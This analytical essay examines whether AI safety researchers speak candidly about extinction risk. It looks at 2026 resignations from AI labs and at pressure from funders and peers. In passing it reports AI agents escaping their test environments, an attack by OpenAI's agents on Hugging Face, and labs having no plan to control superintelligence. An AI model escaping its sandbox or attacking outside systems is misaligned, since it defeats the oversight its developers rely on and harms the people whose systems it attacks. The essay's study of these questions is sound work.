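People who leave an AI company can no longer lose their jobs for speaking, although the contracts some of them signed still bind them. Reporters therefore often treat a former employee's criticism as what the staff privately think. When a researcher criticizes her company after resigning, there are three ways to read it:

1. She held the view while she worked there and hid it.
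2. Her view changed while she worked there, and that is why she left.
3. Her colleagues already knew her view, and leaving only changed the audience.

She misled the people around her only in the first reading. In the second, her earlier statements were candid when she made them. In the third, she was candid at work, though the public may have heard a milder version or nothing at all. More than one reading can apply, since she might change her mind, keep quiet for months and then resign.

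Her colleagues' reactions help show which reading is more likely. If she hid her view, her statement should surprise them. If her view changed, they should remember her sounding calmer before. If they already knew her view, they may wonder why everyone else is surprised.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wasn't a safety researcher, but he wrote about what the people around him believed. In the thread, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and of "gambling with our lives".

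He also claimed that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

A New York Times report carried by The Irish Times quotes messages from a group chat at Anthropic. One employee wrote that Coxon had said what they had all been saying, and another wrote that he "took the group chat public". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon. Benton called his account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

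This fits the third reading best. Coxon had also signed the July letter on pacing AI under his own name, so part of his view was already public. But he told the Times that his decision to leave was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually "snapped". He also said that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had made him more worried. His colleagues apparently knew what he believed, but the strength of his feelings was still changing, so his case also fits the second reading a little.

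Two messages from one chat can't show what most Anthropic employees think. People who discuss AI risk in a group chat are likely to be worried about it, and once a post is famous, people can easily claim they knew all along. The three people who vouched for Coxon by name all work on safety. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, writes on his blog Interconnects that many employees of frontier companies genuinely hold views like Coxon's, but he isn't sure they are a majority. He has no reason to inflate the number, so his guess is somewhat credible.

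### Softer words for the press

Coxon's claim that executives soften their words has less support. He named nobody, and Hubinger's reply confirmed only that people at Anthropic hold the belief. The phrase "broadly accurate" is too general to show whether Benton had noticed senior people saying one thing to reporters and another at work.

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei already gives his 25% chance of disaster in public, and that he told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". An executive who says this on television can't be hiding much about the size of the danger. They did disagree about the remedy. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, while Amodei, in an essay the day before the interview, proposed slowing down without halting the training of models.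 This looks like an ordinary disagreement, since there is no sign that Amodei privately favors a ban.

Marks gave a different reason to think public statements understate employees' worry. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. If senior staff are also the most guarded with reporters, as Coxon claims, the public statements of the most worried employees understate their worry the most. This was Marks's impression, though, and senior staff may seem more concerned only because they feel freer to say so at work.

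Coxon may have put his case more strongly to the largest audience than to a smaller one. In the thread he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The next day he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners under pressure. These statements are consistent if he thinks joining the race is irresponsible in itself, but someone who read only the thread might assume he had watched Anthropic take shortcuts. He also had little time to see any. He says he worked at Anthropic for four months, and paddo reports that critics put it at six weeks.

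### Hubinger's 10%

The clearest figure to come out of the episode was from Hubinger, who hadn't resigned. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that it was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Hubinger added that the risk from present models is low. He worries that superintelligence will arise from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for keeping such a system under control.

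Nolan compares Hubinger's 10% to AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the typical machine learning researcher also gave 10% when asked about humanity losing control of advanced AI. The survey question had no ten-year deadline and counted outcomes short of extinction if they were similarly severe, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming.

The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon, who gave no probability in his thread. Someone collecting former employees' estimates from news reports could easily include a current employee's number by mistake, and conclude that people give higher numbers after they leave.

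### Nine departures

The table covers nine people who criticized AI companies or warned about AI around the time they left. "Unknown" means that accounts of the departure mention no earlier statement. Earlier statements may well exist, especially for Hinton and Leike, who were prominent long before they resigned.

| Who left, and when | In public before leaving | Inside the company before leaving | After leaving | Reading that fits |
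|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Unknown, though he later said he had thought general AI was decades away | Unknown | Expected general AI sooner, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20% | His view changed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Unknown | Tried internal channels first | Nobody would probably control a superintelligence | Colleagues knew |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Can't tell |
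| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Published research on harms from chatbots | Unknown | "The world is in peril" | Can't tell |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | A "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years | Perhaps his view changed |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Signed the July letter | Colleagues shared his view in a group chat | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | Colleagues knew |
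| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | AI could kill everyone | Can't tell |
| Robert O'Callahan, Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Pursuing superintelligence is "inherently irresponsible" | Can't tell |
| Andreas Kirsch, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Wrote that he worried AI would kill everyone | Complained formally about his contract | Published the contract's ban on criticism | Google and the public already knew his view of the risk |

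None of the nine clearly fits the first reading, but some of them may still have hidden their views. A researcher who did so successfully would leave no earlier record of her view, so she would be among the four people whose cases can't be classified. Any of those four might have kept quiet for years, or might have said the same thing at every team meeting.

Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, according to Lichtenberg. He also said he had once expected general AI to be decades away but had since shortened his estimate. So his view changed before he left. If he held back between changing his mind and leaving, the first reading would also apply then.

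Leike's complaint was more about OpenAI's conduct than about AI, and a company's conduct is harder to criticize while still working there. It matters what he told OpenAI's managers, because if he had complained to them for months, his post only repeated the complaint to a different audience.

Kirsch offers the best comparison because he made statements under his own name before and after leaving, a few weeks apart. The Irish Times reports that on September 11, while still a Google DeepMind employee, he wrote that he was worried that AI "will kill us all". After resigning, he published his contract's lifetime ban on criticizing Google. His criticism of the contract was new to the public, though he had already raised it with Google in a formal disclosure in September. This is only one case, but it suggests that leaving frees people to criticize their employer more than it frees them to say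 how dangerous AI is.

Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, where he published work that included a study of chatbot conversations that may distort users' perceptions. In his resignation letter, he wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions in fast-moving organizations, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning*. He may have raised this problem many times at work or never mentioned it.

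### When they chose to speak

Engels, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, announced his departure on September 12, three weeks after leaving and four days after Coxon's thread. He had been free to speak since August but posted when people were paying attention. He may have been busy starting his new job at METR, though the audience seems at least as likely to explain the delay. His wording, "I now think that there's a terrifying chance", suggests that his view had changed but doesn't show when.

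Chughtai, who worked on the same subject at Google DeepMind, followed on September 14. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that he cited how fast AI had improved since he entered the field in early 2022, and the Hugging Face attack in July. His worry may have grown shortly before he resigned, or he may have picked the attack as the example his readers were most likely to know.

Not all the departures that September were connected. O'Callahan, who improved software for designing AI chips, announced on September 25 that he had left because he didn't think his team's goal of making AI much cheaper and faster was good for people. Financial Express' *‘Want future work to be pro-human’* reports that he had chosen the date long before, because of a backpacking trip with friends, and that he denied any connection with the "viral resignations". Readers who saw only the headlines would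 probably have assumed he was following Coxon.

More complete records would settle some of these cases. A researcher who warned her managers has emails or meeting notes that she could show a reporter, though they may contain confidential information. Proving that she hid a view is harder, because she would need a private record from the time. She could create one by leaving a sealed, dated estimate with a lawyer every few months, and later compare the estimates with what she had said at work. Few people plan their departures that carefully, but an outside organization could offer to store the estimates.

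### Staff who speak without leaving

In the same week, several current employees of AI companies said what Coxon had said, so fear of their employers did not silence everyone inside those companies. They included Hubinger, Marks and Benton at Anthropic, Kirsch at Google DeepMind, and Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who wrote under her own name that AI companies needed to "slow down".

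They spoke in a week when it was unusually easy to do so. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay that Saturday. Hubinger's job at Anthropic is to worry about AI risks, and he said in the same post that the company was trying its best. It took more courage to add that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one, because that criticized his employer. Marks made a similar point, writing in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

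The reason so many spoke at once is less clear. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, told the Times that people had long been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist" and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". His organization lobbies for AI regulation, so he has a reason to believe many people secretly agree with him. The blogger thezvi called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they already held once others have done so.

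Lichtenberg describes a less flattering possibility, an information cascade, in which people see many others endorse a belief and adopt it without weighing the evidence. Unlike a preference cascade, which reveals agreement that already existed, an information cascade creates it, but the two look the same on social media.

Many of the people who spoke up in September were probably worried already. Nine employees told the Times that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the Hugging Face hack in July to discuss what to do, and that many agreed AI was being built too quickly. The Anthropic group chat existed before Coxon's thread. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) relays a WIRED interview in which Coxon said that colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". It is less clear whether the many others who joined in online were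 already worried, since most of them had never been asked.

Lambert thinks the culture of the companies distorts what their staff believe, and he says his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic agree that people at the two companies work with "religious energy". He also notes that many of the most worried researchers bet on AI's progress early and have repeatedly been right, which doesn't mean that their next forecast will be right. Both observations are compatible with complete candor, since a researcher may say exactly what she thinks and still have picked up her estimate from her colleagues.

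### The interviews at frominside.ai

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what drives them, has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on a site called frominside.ai. The speakers give their names and show their faces, and some talk about their current employer's main product.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance to a coin toss. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* also describes the interview with Kokotajlo, who expects a superintelligence to be as powerful as a god and thinks nobody knows how to control one.

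Palisade concedes in its FAQ that the sample isn't representative, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people with something to say. Members of safety teams are overrepresented, and the only participant from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, has left the company. Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. It also says in the FAQ that it broadly agrees with Coxon, so people who think the danger is small had little reason to give it an hour-long interview.

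Nanda's figure looks ordinary beside the results of a much larger survey. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The 1,489 who answered gave a median of 10% and an average of 18%, according to Smartmania. Nanda's minimum equals that median, although his figure was for extinction alone. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts approached replied, so its sample may also be unrepresentative, but most respondents were probably outside Palisade's circle.

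One of the interviews addresses the suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing. In it, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to distrust what she says because the lab pays her. The warning is frank, but viewers can't use it to correct for the bias, because a salary could lead her to either overstate or understate the risk.

Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Ladish says he left because AI development needs real government oversight. Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. People who leave and people who stay therefore seem to differ mostly in where they think they can do some good. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, recently announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. In the announcement, she told people considering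 leaving to also consider how to use their "leverage in staying". Comparing the two groups' risk estimates would mostly measure who chose to leave, and would reveal little about how candid employees are.

### Leavers who say nothing

Lichtenberg counts at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements at frontier companies since 2023, a count that covers only departures that made news. Some of these people said much less than others. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in the same month as Leike amid disputes over how much priority to give to safety, but Lichtenberg quotes Leike's post and nothing from Sutskever.

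None of the news reports about these departures gives the number of safety researchers who left without a public statement. As a rough calculation, suppose that a tenth of the safety staff Glass.ai counted, or 37 people, leave in a year. Financial Express names four safety researchers who left in 2026 over such concerns: Sharma, Engels, Chughtai and Benton. If that list is right and complete, the other 33 have not spoken publicly. The share of critics among those who left could then be anywhere from 11%, if the other 33 were content, to nearly 100%, if they were worried and kept quiet.

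Researchers may have many reasons not to criticize an employer after leaving. Some liked their job and found a better one, or moved to a rival company that would not welcome public attacks on the industry. Some may still have contracts that forbid criticism. Others post a warm farewell because they will need a reference, so their audience influences what they say as much as it would if they exaggerated a warning.

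If more worried researchers are more likely to leave, surveys of the remaining staff will also find less worry. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, 30 of whom put the chance of catastrophe above 25%. Over a year, 12 of those 30 leave, along with 3 of the other 70. Of the 85 who remain, 18, or 21%, put the risk above 25%. The company could report that the share of worried safety staff had fallen by nearly a third, although nobody had changed their mind or hidden anything.

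The press also gives far more attention to some former employees who criticize their companies than to others. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, Sharma's about 1 million and Coxon's more than 100 million within days. Coxon was more junior than Leike and, by his own account, revealed no secrets. In Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon attributes the attention to timing, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from their test environments. Lichtenberg also cites public anger at data centers, which was much greater in September than when Leike or Sharma resigned. Attention that depends on such things is a poor guide to which former employees know the most.

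### What critics gain and give up

Coxon had a Wikipedia article a day after his thread. He gave interviews to several publications and said he might become an independent commentator or work for an organization that audits AI companies. Gizmodo remarked that he surely had more choices than a week earlier. Chughtai said his next job would be to help more people work on reducing catastrophic AI risk, which is easier to do when more people are frightened of that risk. Rewards like these give researchers who leave a reason to state their views strongly.

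Wiblin argues from outside the AI companies that their staff should object loudly, and sometimes resign and speak in public. A researcher who accepts that argument will choose her words partly for their effect. Coxon planned his announcement to some extent. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Lambert calls this normal practice and thinks nobody involved expected the thread to spread so far. A prepared statement can still be sincere, but people who prepare a short message for a large audience tend to cut qualifications, and Coxon gave an important one only when Axios asked him.

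However, several of the nine gave something up. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which was reportedly heading for a valuation near $2 trillion, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which his criticism was more likely to hurt than help. Kokotajlo gave up vested equity. Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before joining a nonprofit, and Sharma said he wanted to write and take a degree in poetry. People who only wanted attention could have gotten it with smaller sacrifices. These sacrifices are good evidence that they care about the danger, though the sacrifices don't show whether any of them hid that concern while employed.

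An outside organization could find out more by asking everyone who leaves, including those who say nothing publicly. It could compile staff lists from public profiles a year apart, as Glass.ai did for its list, and send the same short questionnaire to everyone missing from the second. It could ask what they thought of the risk a year before leaving, whom they had told, and whether anything had stopped them from saying more. People's memories of their past opinions are unreliable, and public profiles would miss some people. Hindustan Times, for example, couldn't find a LinkedIn page for Coxon in the days after his thread. Even so, replies from half of 37 leavers would be more informative than another famous resignation.

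## Pressure from funders and peers

Researchers outside AI companies still need money and colleagues. Funders and peers usually have no contract that forbids criticism, but they can turn down a grant application or stop inviting someone to collaborate, and they rarely have to say why. Most of the evidence about this pressure is testimony and argument, much of it from online forums where participants know each other and often share a funder. No experiment seems to have measured it.

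### One large funder

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, recommends grants. Most are paid for by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

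A mid-2026 digest, *AI safety funder bulletin*, lists the other funders. Many of its figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million |
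| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $30 million | About $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 (70% by its own lower count) and will supply about 56% in 2026. A separate tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, put SFF's AI grants at $34 million, so at least the SFF row is about right.

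Coefficient Giving's falling share of funding doesn't necessarily make researchers freer to speak. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of OpenAI's co-founders runs the team that will make the foundation's AI safety grants. A researcher who wants to criticize OpenAI may soon worry more about the foundation than about Coefficient Giving.

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that dependence matters more than the number of funders. He thinks that if an organization's main funder left, often nobody else could take its place. He also writes that he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is first-hand testimony that grantees consider the funder's reaction, but Lewars doesn't name the organizations. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, so the meetings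 may have had nothing to do with AI. Lewars runs a small fund and an advisory firm for donors, and he discloses this conflict of interest.

Applicants can also find out what the funder believes. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking wrote in September that rapid progress had shortened their timelines, and that people who took short timelines seriously "are looking increasingly correct". A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An applicant who expects transformative AI in 2045 therefore has some reason to leave that date out of her proposal. The same post describes most of the work as worth doing even if timelines are long, which should reassure her if she reads it.

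### Criticizing the funder

Much of the money for AI safety comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Scholars who had published a critique of research on existential risk reported that colleagues, many of them senior, had confided that they feared losing funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy if they criticized the movement's central figures. The scholars didn't know whether the fear was justified. A commenter replied that the belief was pervasive but doubted that it was true, pointing to the funding received by the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the scholars worked.

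That is a good reply to the claim that Open Philanthropy punished critics, but it doesn't show that people spoke freely, because researchers who believe that criticism will lose them a grant keep just as quiet when they are mistaken.

Another critic, arguing online with Open Philanthropy's staff, accepted that the organization was happy to work with people who criticized it. But he thought that publicly criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures, the donors it advises, could strongly affect whether a recommended grant went through. If so, applicants have to consider the reaction of a donor whom few of them have met.

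Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, answered several such complaints. He wrote that most guesses he had heard about why it refused a grant were wrong, and that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. He also thought that grantees criticized AI companies too rarely. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he later posted a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticized those companies. After a reader's question, the colleague found that two people on the list, both journalists at Vox, were not grantees. The rest of the list is decent evidence that Open Philanthropy let its grantees criticize AI companies, but it doesn't show whether they felt able to criticize Open Philanthropy.

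Moskovitz has accepted part of this criticism. After Good Ventures withdrew from several fields in 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, described people's reactions to him. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had caused "a chilling effect", apparently among Open Philanthropy's own staff, and said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. However, he was relying on Habryka's impression, and Habryka had lost some funding himself.

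Habryka criticized Open Philanthropy at length under his own name, yet Moskovitz was among the first to put money into a grant program that Habryka announced in 2026, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. But Habryka is well known and has another wealthy backer, Jaan Tallinn, who also funds SFF, so a postdoc with one grant might not expect the same treatment.

Refusals are hard to interpret because funders refuse most applicants. If a funder turns down 80% of proposals and ignores who has criticized it, about eight of every ten critics who apply will still be refused, probably without a full explanation, and all eight can suspect revenge. Testing that suspicion would require comparing the success rates of critics and noncritics whose proposals were of similar quality. A funder could have an outside reviewer score its old applications for quality with the names removed, and then publish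 the comparison.

One person who had worked as a funder wrote that even anonymous surveys don't reveal what grantees think, because a specific complaint has to describe the grant it concerns, which can identify the grantee. Grantees who want to stay anonymous can offer only vague complaints, which a funder can easily dismiss.

### The charge of softening

In October 2023, Leahy and Alfour, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accused many AI safety researchers of misleading the public. Connor Leahy then ran an AI company called Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour worked with him. They said they kept meeting people who reasoned like this:

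1. It would be good if progress toward general AI stopped, but that is politically infeasible.
2. Someone who makes an extreme demand will lose the credibility needed to win smaller ones.
3. It is therefore better to argue for what is feasible and be tactical about the rest, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour call it lying when safety researchers who want to stop AI development take a milder position for tactical reasons. Their example was the support many researchers gave to responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's, which let companies keep building more capable models. They argue that politicians who mostly hear the milder position conclude that few safety researchers want to stop, which makes it harder for the others to say so. People had told Leahy and Alfour that theirs was a minority view.

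The accusers base their claim on private conversations, but they don't say how many there were or who gave the few justifications they quote. They say anyone who thinks a saner world would have stopped can prove them wrong by writing so publicly. Such a statement would make one person's view known, but it wouldn't show how common the view is, because outsiders can't tell whether people who stay silent are hiding it or have never held it.

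Soares makes a similar complaint in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and said this could start in as little as three years. If the guests shared that fear, this was a small case of pluralistic ignorance.

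The official may also have been saying what suited the people he was with. Soares mentions the objection that politicians tell supporters what they want to hear, and he can't share all the details of such dinners. Soares was also promoting a book about the danger of AI at the time.

Of roughly seven national security professionals whom Soares and his co-author approached about that book, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the people they approached who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it in public. This is fairly direct evidence that the audience changes what people say, although it concerns politicians, not researchers.

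### Sincere moderates

Soares had suggested that researchers sound vague to officials partly because they are absorbed in arguments over whether the risk is 25% or 90%. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that he knew nobody who lacked the courage of their convictions for that reason. He said that the people he knew who had worked on SB 1047, a vetoed California AI safety bill, were happy to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints on extreme risks. Soares found even this evasive, because someone who speaks of "extreme risks" can treat them as tiny one day and large the next.

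Soares and Shlegeris know many of the same people and disagree about how those people talk, partly because they disagree about what counts as softening. Their argument over SB 1047 doesn't settle the question. Soares had advised the drafters to name extinction explicitly, while Shlegeris thought a stronger bill would have been less likely to pass. Both could be right, and because a bill is negotiated, its wording is weak evidence of what its drafters believe.

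Other replies defend moderate public positions as sincere. The most popular reply to Leahy and Alfour compared the researchers to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it can pass. The writer argued that she deceives nobody unless she hides her preference when the subject comes up. He or she accepted that concealing a belief can mislead, but objected that most people wouldn't call it a lie.

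One commenter on Soares's post, who seemed to put the risk nearer 25%, doesn't tell people simply that AI development "should stop" because he thinks many possible ways of stopping would make things much worse. He therefore considers it more candid to leave the slogan out. He compares the slogan to Iranian leftists' demand for an end to the Shah's regime, which was right in a sense but turned out badly.

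Muehlhauser has said that since 2010 his "inside view", meaning what the arguments suggest to him directly, has been that superintelligence built under conditions like today's would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He is more agnostic when he also considers comparable cases and other people's opinions. Eliezer Yudkowsky says flatly that everyone would die. Writing as lukeprog, Muehlhauser attributes their difference mainly to disagreement over how confident one can be about poorly understood technology, and less to social pressure on speech. A surveyor who got Muehlhauser's first view in private and his second in public would find a large gap, even though Muehlhauser had concealed nothing.

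Alfour answered his critics in *On lies and liars*, where he defined lying as communicating anything that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This includes omissions, and even sincere statements by someone who has absorbed a group's convenient arguments. The definition suits his purpose of deciding whose statements to rely on, but it doesn't help to measure candor, because a researcher who says exactly what she believes can still count as lying.

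### What people admit about themselves

A few people have admitted to holding back their own views, which is stronger evidence than accusations about colleagues. One person in the debate over Soares's post agreed that it was easy to defend the present course in public without mentioning a wish that nobody were building superintelligence. He said he had sometimes done this and was trying to stop. Someone who promoted the post on LessWrong wrote that he had at times been more cautious about his views than he now wished, partly because others kept advising caution.

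Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who isn't a safety researcher, told Rob Wiblin that in public he had tended to stress benefits to innovation and the spread of technology because those arguments suited the audience. He said those arguments were also true, but that his real motivation was a longer-term worry about power. None of these people admits to stating a falsehood or giving a false probability.

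In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant called OliviaJ agreed that people who withhold their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. She used to make much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington. She may have learned why tact matters there or come under the same pressure herself.

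In 2023 Leahy accused researchers of lying for personal gain. By September 2026 he was saying instead that they had been afraid of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme", according to the New York Times report in The Irish Times. The same report quotes Roy Bahat, who heads the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, saying that sober researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed "are now sounding terrified". If Leahy is right, many of them had been terrified for years. But some may have become terrified only that summer, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face just two months earlier.

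### Pressure to sound more worried

Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) may also be a sign of membership. Someone who gives 30% shows that she has understood the arguments and takes the cause seriously, while someone who gives 1% may have to defend her answer at length. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes young researchers who can train, find money and publish their own work without leaving the field's "ideological island". Disagreement from insiders does these researchers much more harm than disagreement from outsiders.

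Joe Carlsmith, who published a well-known estimate of the risk, broke the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities. Soares argued that this method was biased toward low answers. A forecaster who doubts the higher estimates felt that people in his "social bubble" expected him to accept Soares's argument. He published his doubts anyway, so his account is evidence that the pressure exists, or at least that he felt it, but not that it changes what people say.

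Another complaint is that the field punishes people who give the highest estimates of extinction risk. *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced* reports that colleagues welcome arguments that controlling AI is hard, but withdraw once someone calls it impossible and extinction the default outcome, and treat that person as "outside the tribe". Those colleagues may have withdrawn because they found the argument poor. But if both complaints are accurate, the field rewards estimates in the middle, so a researcher who privately believes 2% would state a higher number and one who believes 99% would state a lower one. This herding toward a local consensus would make the field look more united than it is, without necessarily changing the average.

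Researchers also gain when their subject is considered important. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and it encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent. It has also started a program for people who want to found safety organizations, including staff at frontier companies. A researcher who concluded that the danger was small would weaken the case for funding her own work.

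The growth in funding doesn't show that anyone exaggerates, because rapid progress in AI would increase both concern and funding. Financial incentives also run the other way, since some people could earn more at an AI company, and several former employees gave up equity or turned down offers because they were worried. But their choices aren't evidence that researchers whose pay has risen with the field's budget are candid.

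### Is the danger a sales pitch?

Skeptics also say that AI companies profit from talk of extinction because it makes their products seem powerful. If such talk reliably helped sales, the heads of the largest technology companies would presumably use it more. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about general AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has perhaps gained more from AI than any other company, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

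Sam Altman's record fits the charge better. In February 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 doesn't mention extinction. His record would look the same if he had used fear to attract money and talent and dropped it once he had a product to sell, if he had become more optimistic, or if he was still afraid but had learned not to say so to investors.

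When Altman offered in September 2026 to slow down alongside OpenAI's rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, according to The Irish Times. Warnings might make the shares more attractive by making the technology sound powerful, but an offer to slow down seems unlikely to appeal to investors. Each company would lose less by slowing down if its competitors did too, but the companies feared that such an agreement would break antitrust law.

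Even if talk of danger helps the companies, their researchers may not be exaggerating. A company can profit from an employee's sincere fear, for example by arranging more interviews for her than for her calmer colleagues. In about 2023, an employee at one of the leading companies told a journalist that he had privately discussed the danger with nearly everyone relevant, and that their concern was usually genuine. His account is weaker because he is unnamed and works in the industry, but a campaign of exaggeration would be hard to run without the people he talked to.

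### How to tell understatement from overstatement

Funders and peers could push different researchers in opposite directions, and a survey average would hide this. Suppose ten researchers all believe the risk is 20%. Five who deal with officials and AI companies say 10%, and five who apply to funders worried about catastrophe say 30%. The average is still 20%, although none of them reported what they believe. Studies therefore need to compare people by the audience they depend on, and look for patterns that only one of the two kinds of pressure would produce.

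| Evidence | If researchers understate | If researchers overstate |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's private and public estimates, given in the same week | The private one is higher | The private one is lower |
| Estimates from people with secure incomes and from people applying for grants | Secure people give higher ones | Secure people give lower ones |
| Estimates before and after someone moves to unrelated work | They rise | They fall |
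| Dated forecasts of what AI will be able to do | AI gets there sooner than forecast | AI gets there later than forecast |

The first comparison is the best, because differences in the others could have other explanations. People with secure incomes are usually older and may have formed their views when AI was weaker. Some people may leave the field because they stopped worrying. The accuracy of a forecast depends on judgment as well as candor, and a person can be right about AI's abilities and still exaggerate the chance that it kills everyone.

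Dated forecasts have the advantage that many already exist. If researchers had been shortening their timelines to please funders, AI progress should repeatedly have been slower than they predicted. Coefficient Giving thinks progress has instead been faster than forecast, though it is judging forecasts that it had reason to reward. An outside group could compare the accuracy of forecasts that researchers made in grant applications with the accuracy of those they made elsewhere.

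### Junior researchers and prestigious colleagues

Peer pressure may be strongest on people who have just joined the field. A young AI safety researcher interviewed under the name Hamlet for *The Seeker's Game* vigilantly avoided asking stupid questions because he perceived rampant elitism in Berkeley. He later endorsed his statements less strongly. He was hiding his ignorance rather than a belief about risk, but someone afraid to ask a basic question is unlikely to tell a famous colleague that her risk estimate makes no sense.

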